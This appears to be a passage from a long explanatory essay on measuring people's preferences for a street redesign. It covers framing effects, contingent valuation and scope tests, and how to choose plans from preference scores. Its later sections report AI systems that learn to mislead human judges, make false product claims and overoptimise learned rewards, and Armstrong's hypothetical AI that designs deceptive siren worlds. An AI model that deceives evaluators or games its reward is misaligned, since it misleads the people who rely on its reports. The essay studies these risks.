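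In 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, the strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16). The two responses differed in formatting in 7,082 pairs, so a strength of 0.17 means people chose the more structured response in about 62% of those. The toolkit doesn't combine the traits into one prediction, so it doesn't measure what share of choices they predict together. Adding up the strengths wouldn't give that share either, because traits overlap. For instance, longer responses often have more headings.

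On another dataset, length had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers suggest that non-experts, and AI judges even more so, may follow simpler rules. A city that asked a language model to choose instead of its residents might therefore get choices that are easier to describe than the residents' own.

Two tools can also measure the same named trait differently. When *Feedback Forensics* and another tool, VibeCheck, measured length on the same choices with the same AI judge, one gave a strength of 0.23 and the other gave almost zero. They agreed on the direction of eight of the ten traits tested. When compared with human labels, the AI judge used for the main results picked the same response as people 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for factual correctness.

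### When statements and choices disagree

Suppose residents say that trees matter more than parking, but keep choosing plans with more parking. One explanation is that they lack insight into what they want. As Chen and colleagues recount, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have limited access to the causes of their judgements and rely on plausible theories to explain them. Later experiments found that people can even explain choices they never made. If a lack of insight explains the mismatch, residents want parking more than they realise, and the city should give more weight to their choices.

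The other explanation is that residents know what they want but choose badly. They may be in a hurry, or swayed by a drawing with an empty parking space in the foreground. In that case the city should give more weight to what they say they want, or help them choose more carefully.

Before picking either explanation, the city should check that it measured the right thing. In PRISM, much of the apparent gap between stated priorities and scores depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. Residents who say they care about trees might mean shade, and the plan with fewer trees might have more of it. They might also want different things on different streets.

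If the gap remains, experiments could help to tell the two explanations apart.

| Experiment | If people lack insight | If they choose hastily or superficially |
|---|---|---|
| Give people more time | Their choices stay the same | Their choices move towards their stated priorities |
| Give both plans drawings in the same style and descriptions of equal length | Their choices still conflict with their priorities | Their choices fit their priorities better |
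| Show people the pattern in their choices and let them choose again | They accept the pattern and revise their priorities | They reject the pattern and change their choices |
| Ask again after they have lived with the result | They are happier if they got what they chose | They are happier if they got what they said they wanted |

The third experiment needs a control group that sees a made-up pattern, because people who can explain choices they never made may also accept a false account of their own choices.

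Chen and colleagues propose a related experiment that would vary attributes and concrete features separately and ask people about both before they score anything. The existing evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Experts' weaker preference for length slightly supports the idea that careful judges rely less on surface features, but experts still clearly preferred longer responses, and length isn't just a surface feature if longer responses contain more. Both explanations could also be true of the same person, who may underestimate how much she wants parking and also be swayed by sunny drawings.

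Reversing the votes against refusals in Chatbot Arena doesn't show what the voters wanted either. Some may have been testing the chatbots, and others may have really wanted the toxic content. The researchers had good safety reasons to overrule both groups, but in doing so they were deciding how models should behave.

### A checklist

When a city checks its descriptions of residents' preferences against their choices, its predictions can only be as accurate as the consistency of residents' answers allows. Suppose residents give the same answer 80% of the time when asked twice, and their mistakes are random and independent. Each answer then matches their underlying preference about 89% of the time, so even a perfect model of those preferences couldn't predict more than about 89% of their answers.

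| Measure | What to compare it with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy, the share of hidden choices that the descriptions predict | Guessing, a language model without the descriptions, and a wordless model | Whether people would endorse the reasons behind their choices, and rare outcomes that hardly affect the average |
| Agreement between askings, the share of repeated questions that get the same answer | The agreement expected from random answers | Stable mistakes, and any slant in wording that both askings share |
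| Endorsement, whether people accept a description of their preferences as their own | How readily they accept a description of somebody else's | Whether the description predicts anything, since people also liked film summaries that predicted no better |

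## How wording changes the answers

The redesign would leave 8 of the street's 20 mature trees. A description can say that the street loses 12 of its 20 trees, keeps 8 of them, or loses 60% of them. People respond differently to versions like these, even though they contain the same information. Whoever writes the description therefore partly shapes the preference that the system records, even if every version is accurate and complete.

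### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and another with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group saw the same two programmes described by the number of deaths, so the certain option read "400 people will die". Only 22% chose it.

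The two wordings imply different baselines. "200 will be saved" describes the outcome relative to a world in which all 600 die, while "400 will die" describes it relative to one in which nobody does. People seem to avoid gambling with a gain but gamble more readily to escape a loss. Part of the effect may come from what each sentence leaves unstated, since "200 will be saved" doesn't state outright what happens to the other 400.

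The effect is real but probably smaller than it first appeared. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with over 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect about half the original size. *CoBRA* (2025), which turns classic experiments into tests for AI agents, describes a similar result in which people were more likely to buy insurance when the description presented the risk as a potential loss.

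More information might weaken the effect of wording. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models and Human Decision Makers* (2026), students could open cards with extra facts before choosing. There was a 19-point gap between the two wordings when students opened at most one card, and no clear gap when they opened more. But the students chose how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been harder to sway anyway. Two of the six language models in the study kept gaps of 28 to 66 points even with the cards. If a city used such a model to stand in for its residents, the model's answers could depend more on the wording than the residents' own would.

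### Asking the public about an oil spill

For decades, environmental economists have described two states of the world to the public in surveys. They describe a change that isn't sold in shops, such as a cleaner river, and ask people what they would pay for it. The method is called contingent valuation because the value is contingent on the scenario described.

The best-known example followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when a tanker spilled 11 million gallons into Prince William Sound in March 1989. The state of Alaska wanted to know the dollar value of the loss to Americans who would never go there. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, describe the survey they ran for the state. They spent 18 months developing it, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then visited a national sample of households and spent almost half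 of each 40-minute interview explaining what the spill had done and how a programme of escort ships could prevent another like it.

Many of the design decisions were about wording. The interviewers gave the number of dead birds found (22,600) and the estimated total (75,000 to 150,000), but said that no species was in danger of extinction and that the populations should recover within three to five years. They showed photographs of living animals but none of oil-covered birds. The list of harmed mammals included three species with zero deaths, because some people in the trials had assumed those species had suffered too. Evidently, people don't always assume that whatever a description leaves out is unchanged.

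Each household voted for or against the programme at a given price, which it would pay once as a tax. It then voted again, at a higher price if it had voted in favour and a lower one if it hadn't. In the first vote, support was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. In one of two pilots that compared forms of payment, people offered less through a tax than through higher oil prices.

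Different statistical methods also gave different results from the same answers. Fitting a curve to all the answers gave a median of $30 per household and a mean of $97. Allowing for people who would pay nothing lowered the mean to $79, and a method that assumed no particular curve shape gave a lower bound of about $54.

### Do people pay more for more?

Exxon, which faced a claim for damages, funded research into whether such surveys could be trusted. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), shoppers at two malls near Atlanta read about migratory birds that die after landing in ponds of waste oil. Covers over the ponds would prevent the deaths. Three groups read questionnaires that differed only in the number of birds.

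| Deaths prevented each year | Average payment offered | Median payment offered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

Asking about saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average offer by only 10%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If a preference model learned a value per bird from these answers, the value would be about $0.04 in the group asked about fewer birds and $0.0004 in the group asked about more.

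Desvousges and colleagues also used two question formats to ask people what they would pay for a plan to limit the damage from oil spills. When asked to name the most they would pay, 3% said $1,000 or more, but 34% agreed to pay $1,000 when asked to say yes or no to that price.

The US agency that was writing the rules for oil-spill damages then appointed a panel of experts, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) concluded that carefully run surveys could give courts a starting point. But the panel would judge a survey unreliable if people's answers did not respond adequately to the size of the damage. This check is now called a scope test.

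The panel found the bird result striking but noted a possible fault in the wording. The questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%". People who thought in percentages may have seen both numbers as tiny and treated the programmes as nearly the same.

Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies and found that 46% passed a scope test and 54% failed. The failure rate was 49% up to 2001 and 59% afterward.

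Passing a scope test can also mean little, because a large enough survey will detect even a tiny increase in what people would pay. Economists therefore also calculate a scope elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which payments rise when the amount of the good rises by 1%. A hundredfold increase in birds would raise payments by only 58% if the elasticity were 0.1, but tenfold if it were 0.5. Burrows and colleagues could calculate the elasticity for 21 studies, of which nine were below 0.1 and only three were above 0.5.

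Researchers disagree about how large a response is large enough. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) argued in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* that most studies don't allow anyone to judge this. They also criticised a study that had passed the usual test, arguing that the response in it was too weak. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), whose study it was, replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the critics had misread it. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) repeated 52 comparisons between groups from 16 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, and found that whether a difference is statistically significant can also depend on which formula researchers use to estimate the payments.

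A weak response to size can also have reasonable explanations. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) lists 13 explanations from earlier research. For instance, people may value the first few hectares of a forest much more than the next few, or doubt that a larger programme would work. In the paper's own survey about oil spills in Arctic Norway, people offered 1,086 kroner to prevent a small spill and 1,869 to prevent a very large one, but the differences between neighbouring sizes were not statistically significant. The response to size became clearer when the researchers accounted for how likely people thought the plan was to succeed.

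Better presentation may help. Chung (2025) asked separate groups what they would pay to protect 20% or 50% of the Amazon rainforest, after a virtual reality presentation or a high-quality video. The elasticity was 0.588 with virtual reality and 0.576 with video, so in both cases people would pay about 70% more to protect two and a half times as much forest. A city that can't give every resident a headset could therefore use video instead.

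### Descriptions written by language models

In the Alaskan survey, a team spent 18 months on one description. A system that uses a language model could write thousands in a day, and nobody would test most of them in a focus group.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) measured how often models change the tone of what they summarise. Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and another model classified each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the original's in about 22% of cases. Summaries also tended to resemble the beginning of a text more than the middle or end, markedly so in about 6% of cases.

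The models were small or old even in 2025, so current ones may do better. Alessa and colleagues also measured only the texts, not their effect on readers. They assumed from older framing research that a change of tone would influence people. The 8.6-point shift in verdicts on the detective stories gives some idea of how large that influence can be, but those arguments were rewritten to exploit a bias, whereas summaries usually change the tone by accident.

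For product reviews, the most common change in all four models was turning a positive review into a neutral summary. A city that asked several models to describe its plan might therefore get several descriptions with the same slant.

One correction that Alessa and colleagues tested makes a model less likely to use negative words. This might suit a news summary that would otherwise sound too gloomy, but it would be a bad idea when describing a street that is about to lose most of its trees. Another correction divides the source text into three parts and gives each the same share of the summary. A system that describes differences between world states could similarly give each difference a sentence of similar length and randomise the order.

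### Asking for reasons

Asking people to explain themselves can also change what they prefer. In a 1991 study, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who just tasted and rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. The average correlation was only 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam.

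Wilson and Schooler proposed that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, then adjust their preferences to fit. A resident who has to justify her choice of street may likewise mention parking and journey times because they are easy to name and count, and then give less weight to how pleasant the street is to walk along.

A 1993 study by Wilson, Schooler and others provides better evidence that analysing reasons can worsen preferences, because it measured people's satisfaction with their own choices rather than their agreement with experts about jam. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. The two studies come from overlapping teams, so the poster study is not an independent replication.

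This complicates preference models that learn from reasons as well as choices. The simplest precaution is to ask for the choice first. Arrow and colleagues recommended asking "Why did you vote yes/no?" only after the vote, and the Alaskan survey did this. It works less well when a system asks twenty questions in a row, because people explain one choice just before making the next. The city could ask only half the residents for reasons and check whether the two halves' later choices differ.

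### Trying the remedies on the street

Suppose residents weigh every loss one and a half times as heavily as an equal gain. We can use this invented figure to work out what reversing the baseline would do.

If the description starts from today's street, the redesign saves 3 minutes, a gain of 1.2, but removes parking and trees, which count for 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 because they are losses. The value difference is −1.05, and 26% of residents accept the redesign. If the description instead starts from the redesign and asks whether people would go back to the old street, going back gains 1.5 in parking and trees and loses 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 in journey time. The value difference is −0.3, so 43% would go back and 57% prefer the redesign.

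The same residents thus reject the redesign by a large majority when it is a change and support it when it is the baseline. The exchange rate also shifts, from 2.7 trees per minute in the first calculation to 6 in the second. Averaging each feature's weights across the two versions recovers the original example's rate of four trees per minute, but only because losses count one and a half times as much as gains for every feature. If people felt the loss of trees especially strongly, the averaged rate would be wrong.

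Using several wordings of the same baseline takes fewer resources, but the wordings have to be independent of each other. Different models may share a slant, so having the plan's supporters and opponents write one version each would be safer. Arrow and colleagues similarly suggested that both sides in a lawsuit should approve a survey's critical features in advance where possible.

Adding quantities helps clarify vague phrases such as "some trees". Lopes and Kipperberg cite a review that found answers more sensitive to scope when surveys described changes in absolute numbers. They also cite a study in which adding the label "natural park" made people less sensitive to how much forest a programme would protect. However, people hardly responded to the numbers in the bird questionnaire, even though they were exact. Percentages can also be a problem, because the same 12 trees may be 60% of the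 street's mature trees and 0.1% of the city's. A good description would give the count and the total on the street, and mention both the trees that go and those that stay.

The city can run its own scope test to check whether residents respond to the number of trees, asking one group about a redesign that removes 3 trees, another about 6 and a third about 12. With the original weights, acceptance should be 65%, 57% and 43%, respectively. About 80 residents in each group would be enough to tell 65% from 43%. If all three groups give about the same answer, the weight of −0.1 per tree is meaningless.

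Asking the same question again later shows whether an answer depended on a passing mood or that week's news. Arrow and colleagues recommended averaging separate samples taken at different times, and thought that a clear trend across them would cast doubt on the result. But if the wording is slanted, it can bias every sample in the same way. The invented results below show how the checks work together on two streets, with 400 residents answering each version.

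| Version of the question | Prefer the redesign, Elm Street | Prefer the redesign, Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| "The street loses 12 of its 20 mature trees" | 43% | 26% |
| "The street keeps 8 of its 20 mature trees" | 45% | 48% |
| The redesign as the baseline | 41% | 57% |
| The original wording, with only 3 trees lost | 65% | 28% |
| The original wording, six months later | 44% | 27% |

With 400 answers, chance can move a figure by about 5 points either way. On Elm Street, the result changes only when the plan does, as we should expect from a stable preference. On Mill Street, reversing the baseline more than doubles the result, while sparing nine trees barely changes it. But Mill Street's answers are as steady over six months as Elm Street's, so a city that only repeated the question later would have wrongly trusted them.

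Wording is a better explanation for most of the scope result than a principled objection to felling any healthy tree. Some Mill Street residents may hold that principle. For them, felling three trees is as bad as felling twelve, and the system should record a rule instead of a weight per tree. But people who held the principle firmly would object however the city described the felling, and many residents don't.

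### Whether there is a preference to find

Economists usually treat results like Mill Street's as bad measurement. Desvousges and colleagues list the assumptions this requires, including that people have well-defined preferences and that these don't depend on the survey. On this view, four trees per minute could be the residents' real exchange rate, and each wording distorts it in a different direction. The remedy would then be a better survey. The stronger response to scope in Chung's study supports this view, as does the fall in votes in Alaska as the price rose.

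The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form their preferences in the course of answering. His best evidence came from experiments he began with Sarah Lichtenstein, in which many people chose a bet with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws it to the chance of winning. Neither question is obviously the right one. If residents form their preferences in this way, the figure of four trees per minute results from the city's decision to average the answers to the two wordings, not from a preference residents already had.

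The rising failure rate in scope tests fits Slovic's view better, since surveys of preferences that already exist should improve with practice. This is weak evidence, because the kinds of surveys and the goods they cover may also have changed. A more direct test would start two groups of residents with opposite wordings, then give both groups all the facts, every version of the question and time to discuss them. If the groups' answers converge, the residents probably already had a preference to measure, but if the answers still differ, the first wording helped create the preference.

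Whether the city discovers a preference or helps create it probably depends on the feature. A resident who relies on a disabled parking bay will want to keep it however the city words the question, so the city can reasonably claim to have discovered what she wants. But hardly anyone has worked out how many trees they would give up for a minute of travel time, so the city's wording partly decides their answer. For questions like this, the city should publish every version it used and the result each produced.

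## Choosing outcomes on the basis of the answers

Once a city knows roughly how residents weigh minutes against trees, it can use those weights to choose a plan. Armstrong's 2017 proposal ends with this step. The AI turns the original instruction into a measure, G(w, ω), of how far the described variables move in the right direction from the present world w to another world ω.

The chosen world has to meet two conditions. Its variables must describe it well, which is for the devil's advocate to test, and it must do well on G. Armstrong named three ways to use the score without choosing between them:

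- Maximising means picking the world with the highest score.
- Satisficing means accepting any world whose score reaches a set threshold.
- Quantilising means ranking a set of ordinary options and drawing one at random from the top fraction q, such as the best 1%.

### Five plans for the street

Suppose the city scores five invented plans against today's street. G is the difference in value under the original weights. The last column also counts effects that nobody asked residents about.

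| Plan | Minutes saved | Parking lost | Trees lost | G | Value with everything counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the pedestrian crossings | 6 | 0 | 0 | +2.4 | −1.6 |
| Make the street one-way | 4 | 5 | 2 | +1.3 | +1.0 |
| Add a bus lane | 3 | 20 | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Change the signals | 2 | 0 | 6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| The redesign | 3 | 15 | 12 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Maximising G selects the plan that removes the crossings, which is the worst of the five. Satisficing with a threshold of +0.5 accepts the first three plans, and a random choice among them averages +0.07. Quantilising with q at 40% draws at random from the top two and averages −0.3.

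Quantilising looks poor here because one ordinary plan in five is harmful. But it does limit the risk, because no option can be more than 1/q times as likely to be picked as in a random draw from the whole set. The crossings plan reaches that limit, with a 20% chance in a random draw and a 50% chance here, 2.5 times as much. If only one ordinary plan in 10,000 were harmful, quantilising with q at 1% would pick a harmful plan at most 1% of the time, however well it scored, while maximising would pick it every time if it scored highest.

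A competent devil's advocate would mention the crossings, and the city would add them to the list. The choice of rule matters for plans whose faults the advocate misses.

### Scores far from the present

Armstrong's descriptions are reliable only in worlds close to the present, but a search for high scores leads to worlds less like it. No ordinary change takes ten minutes off a twelve-minute journey. A search for a plan that does might find one that makes the street so unpleasant that only a few fast drivers still use it. The average journey time would then correctly be given as two minutes, but residents cared about journey time because they wanted to get somewhere, and most of them would no longer make the journey.

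The weights also become unreliable. If residents' answers all concerned savings of a few minutes, the figure of 0.4 per minute is a guess for much larger savings.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In 2014, Armstrong described a danger that remains even when every variable keeps its meaning. He imagined a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil but can only design future worlds and show them to people, each with a plan for bringing it about. If people approve of a world, it becomes real. The AI would design a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering where nobody will look. It could do this because any inspection, including clever follow-up questions, is far simpler than a whole world.

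The argument holds without the evil AI. If siren worlds are possible, an unrestricted search through all possible worlds will find them even if no one designed them.

Armstrong accepted that good worlds might outnumber siren worlds, since hiding harm takes extra machinery, but he thought the search would then find *marketing worlds*, which are optimised only to seem good. People in a really good world don't keep telling possible observers that they are happy. He compared two superintelligences competing for the top score on some scale, one with independent, happy people and one with lifelike puppets. The second has an advantage because its puppets can do whatever scores best. More checks wouldn't solve the problem, because the search would then favour worlds that pass those checks too.

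### Searching less

Armstrong's remedies all weaken the search. The first is to choose at random among worlds that people judge good enough. Siren and marketing worlds are rare, and the search selects them only because they score so high.

The second is to look at a limited number of worlds. In Armstrong's example, one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world. A random sample of 10¹⁰² worlds would then contain about 100 acceptable ones and almost certainly none of the dangerous ones. A sample of 10¹²¹ would contain about ten dangerous ones, and one of them would rank highest. A commenter suggested taking the first acceptable world instead of the best in the sample, and Armstrong agreed that this was better.

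The third is to consider only decisions that people really face. Twenty-five yes-or-no choices give 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) worlds. That is probably too few to include a marketing world by chance, but some of the worlds should be acceptable because the decisions matter. Armstrong added the crucial condition that none of the choices switches on an AI that itself optimises for passing the inspection.

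Commenters pointed out several problems with this. If an evil AI chooses which worlds people see, it can show them only siren worlds, so the first one they find acceptable will be bad despite looking good. Dangerous worlds may also be common, because a future run by an AI with slightly wrong values might look very good, and such futures could outnumber those run by an AI with the right values.

The most persistent objection was that loosening one constraint doesn't improve qualities that were never measured. If those qualities are unrelated to the score among acceptable worlds, the top-scoring world is no worse on them than a random acceptable world, and it is better on everything measured. Armstrong replied that goods compete for resources, so a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples.

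Both sides seem right about different variables. If the fastest plan happens to have ugly lamp posts, choosing a slower plan won't bring nicer ones. But the crossings plan is fast *because* it removes the crossings, so a slower plan is more likely to keep them. Weakening the search therefore helps only against harms that raise the score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about trained systems. If a measure overstates every option by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so searching harder does no harm.

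Christiano, whose proposal inspired the post, questioned why the search would be more powerful than the process that evaluates its results. Researchers have since measured how powerful a search the data behind a learned preference model can support.

### How far a learned model can be pushed

These experiments usually replace people with a large "gold" model whose scores count as the truth. A smaller preference model learns from the gold model's choices, and a search then looks for outputs that the smaller model scores highly. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the smaller model's score almost always keeps rising, but the gold score rises at first and then often falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had measured this pattern the same year, but they found no clear rule for how it depends on the amount of preference data.

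Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons the model learned from, and let K measure how far the search moves away from ordinary outputs. Taking the best of N outputs gives K = ln N − (N − 1)/N. The greatest achievable improvement is then roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

The limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M options. If the options' values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M options is on average at most about σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean. Searching harder can't beat that, because the comparisons give no information about which of the remaining options are good.

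The researchers tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and searches over as many as 8,192 responses per prompt. The formula closely fitted the best gold scores, although a plain logarithm of M did almost as well in several tests. More data brings diminishing returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. All the experiments used a gold model, so they don't show how closely the formula would fit real people's preferences.

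Setting ln M equal to K suggests a rule of thumb of about one comparison for every three options searched. By this rule, choosing the best of Armstrong's 33.5 million worlds would take about 12 million comparisons. The rule overestimates the comparisons needed for features on the city's list, because the theory treats the options' values as independent, whereas one answer about trees is informative about every plan that affects trees. It is too optimistic about the crossings, which aren't on the list, because no number of answers will help if no question mentions them.

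Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a theoretical reason to stay close to the present. In their example, a robot that acts at random falls over and does little harm, while a superintelligent robot that expertly pursues a random goal rearranges the world into something nobody wanted. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed measure of outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. A less capable agent with the same measure can do a lot of good.

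This partly answers the objection about unmeasured qualities. The top-scoring world may be no worse than a random one in those qualities, but a random *possible* world would be terrible, because most arrangements of matter contain nothing that people value. Choosing randomly among ordinary plans for a street is much safer, because they leave most of today's world in place. The proof assumes that nearly all outcomes are worth far less than what we have now, and readers who doubt this needn't accept the conclusion.

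The proof also applies to a fixed measure, but a city can ask its residents again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of collecting preferences, fitting a model to them and optimising against it. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer.) The gap between the learned score and the gold score shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the gap never closed completely.

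### Convincing without being correct

A system trained on people's approval might also learn to describe its plans more attractively instead of finding better ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence for this from a study in which people judged whether a model's answers were correct. After training on approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often. Their false positive rate rose by 24% for questions about a story and 18% for programming.

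Those results now look doubtful. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original experiment's code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only reward answers that sounded right. When the researchers supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour disappeared. They reran only one setting and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original paper greatly overstated its effect.

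The flawed setup may still resemble the city's position, because residents who vote on a description of a future street they can't inspect are like judges who haven't read the story.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of situation using a shopping assistant that answered questions about products whose features the customer couldn't see. One version of the assistant learned from ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings they gave after seeing whether the purchase would have met their needs. The researchers then tested both versions on 200 real people.

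| | Rated straight away | Rated after seeing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with both assistants until they learned what they had bought. In a related experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how often such an assistant claimed that a product had the feature a customer wanted. When the assistant had no information about the feature, training on immediate satisfaction raised the rate from 20.9% to 84.5%. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal estimates of what was true didn't get much worse, but its claims stopped following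 them.

Descriptions can also become more persuasive with hardly any extra lying. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. For one model's product descriptions, the share with misrepresentations rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, yet real people chose the trained model's version 56.2% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that corresponds to a value difference of 0.25, or two and a half trees on the street.

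These were small models with simple training, so the exact figures won't carry over to current systems. The remedy in *RLHS* should carry over better because it removes the incentive to exaggerate. A city can also remove that incentive by having a separate world model produce the forecasts, and by never basing the description-writing system's reward on how many residents say yes.

### Small changes, new questions

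The evidence favours a cautious procedure in which the city considers only plans whose effects stay within the range residents have already answered questions about. It carries out one plan, or tries it with temporary barriers, and then asks residents about the next change from the new baseline. It stops when the descriptions no longer predict residents' verdicts.

Those verdicts must come from people who have seen more than the description, such as residents who have lived with the temporary barriers for a week. If the weights correctly predict 65% of such verdicts at first, about 145 answers are enough to detect a fall to 55%, by the same standards as for the exam. Such a fall would suggest that something missing from the list has started to matter, and the city should look for it before continuing.

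A series of small steps can add up to a large change that nobody voted for. Giving up one tree to save 18 seconds has a value difference of +0.02, so a bare majority would accept it, but after twenty such votes the street would have no mature trees left. Every few rounds, the city should therefore also ask about the whole change since the beginning. Small steps can also miss plans that only work when complete, such as a tram line.

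The procedure also takes a lot of time from the people who answer. Smaller changes produce smaller majorities, which take more answers to detect. Suppose a plan is worth +1.0 in total, and the city wants to confirm that each step is an improvement before taking the next. The table assumes that each resident's vote takes 3 to 10 minutes, which is how long participants in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* had to judge each answer.

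| Equal steps | Value of each step | Acceptance of each step | Answers per step | Answers in total | Hours of residents' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 73% | 27 | 27 | 1 to 5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 62% | 101 | 202 | 10 to 34 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 55% | 620 | 3,100 | 155 to 517 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 52% | 2,470 | 24,700 | 1,235 to 4,117 |

Halving the size of the steps makes the total number of answers about eight times as large, because there are twice as many steps and each needs four times as many answers. With ten steps, one in ten people in a city of 250,000 would have to answer a question. Checking the predictions after each step adds 7 to 24 hours per round.

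The city could save time by pooling answers across steps in one preference model, but it would then be relying on old weights in new conditions, which the small steps were meant to avoid. Varying the size of the steps makes more sense. A painted bus lane is easy to remove, so the city can add the whole lane at once and ask people afterwards. Felling a mature tree can't be undone, so the city should ask most of its questions first.
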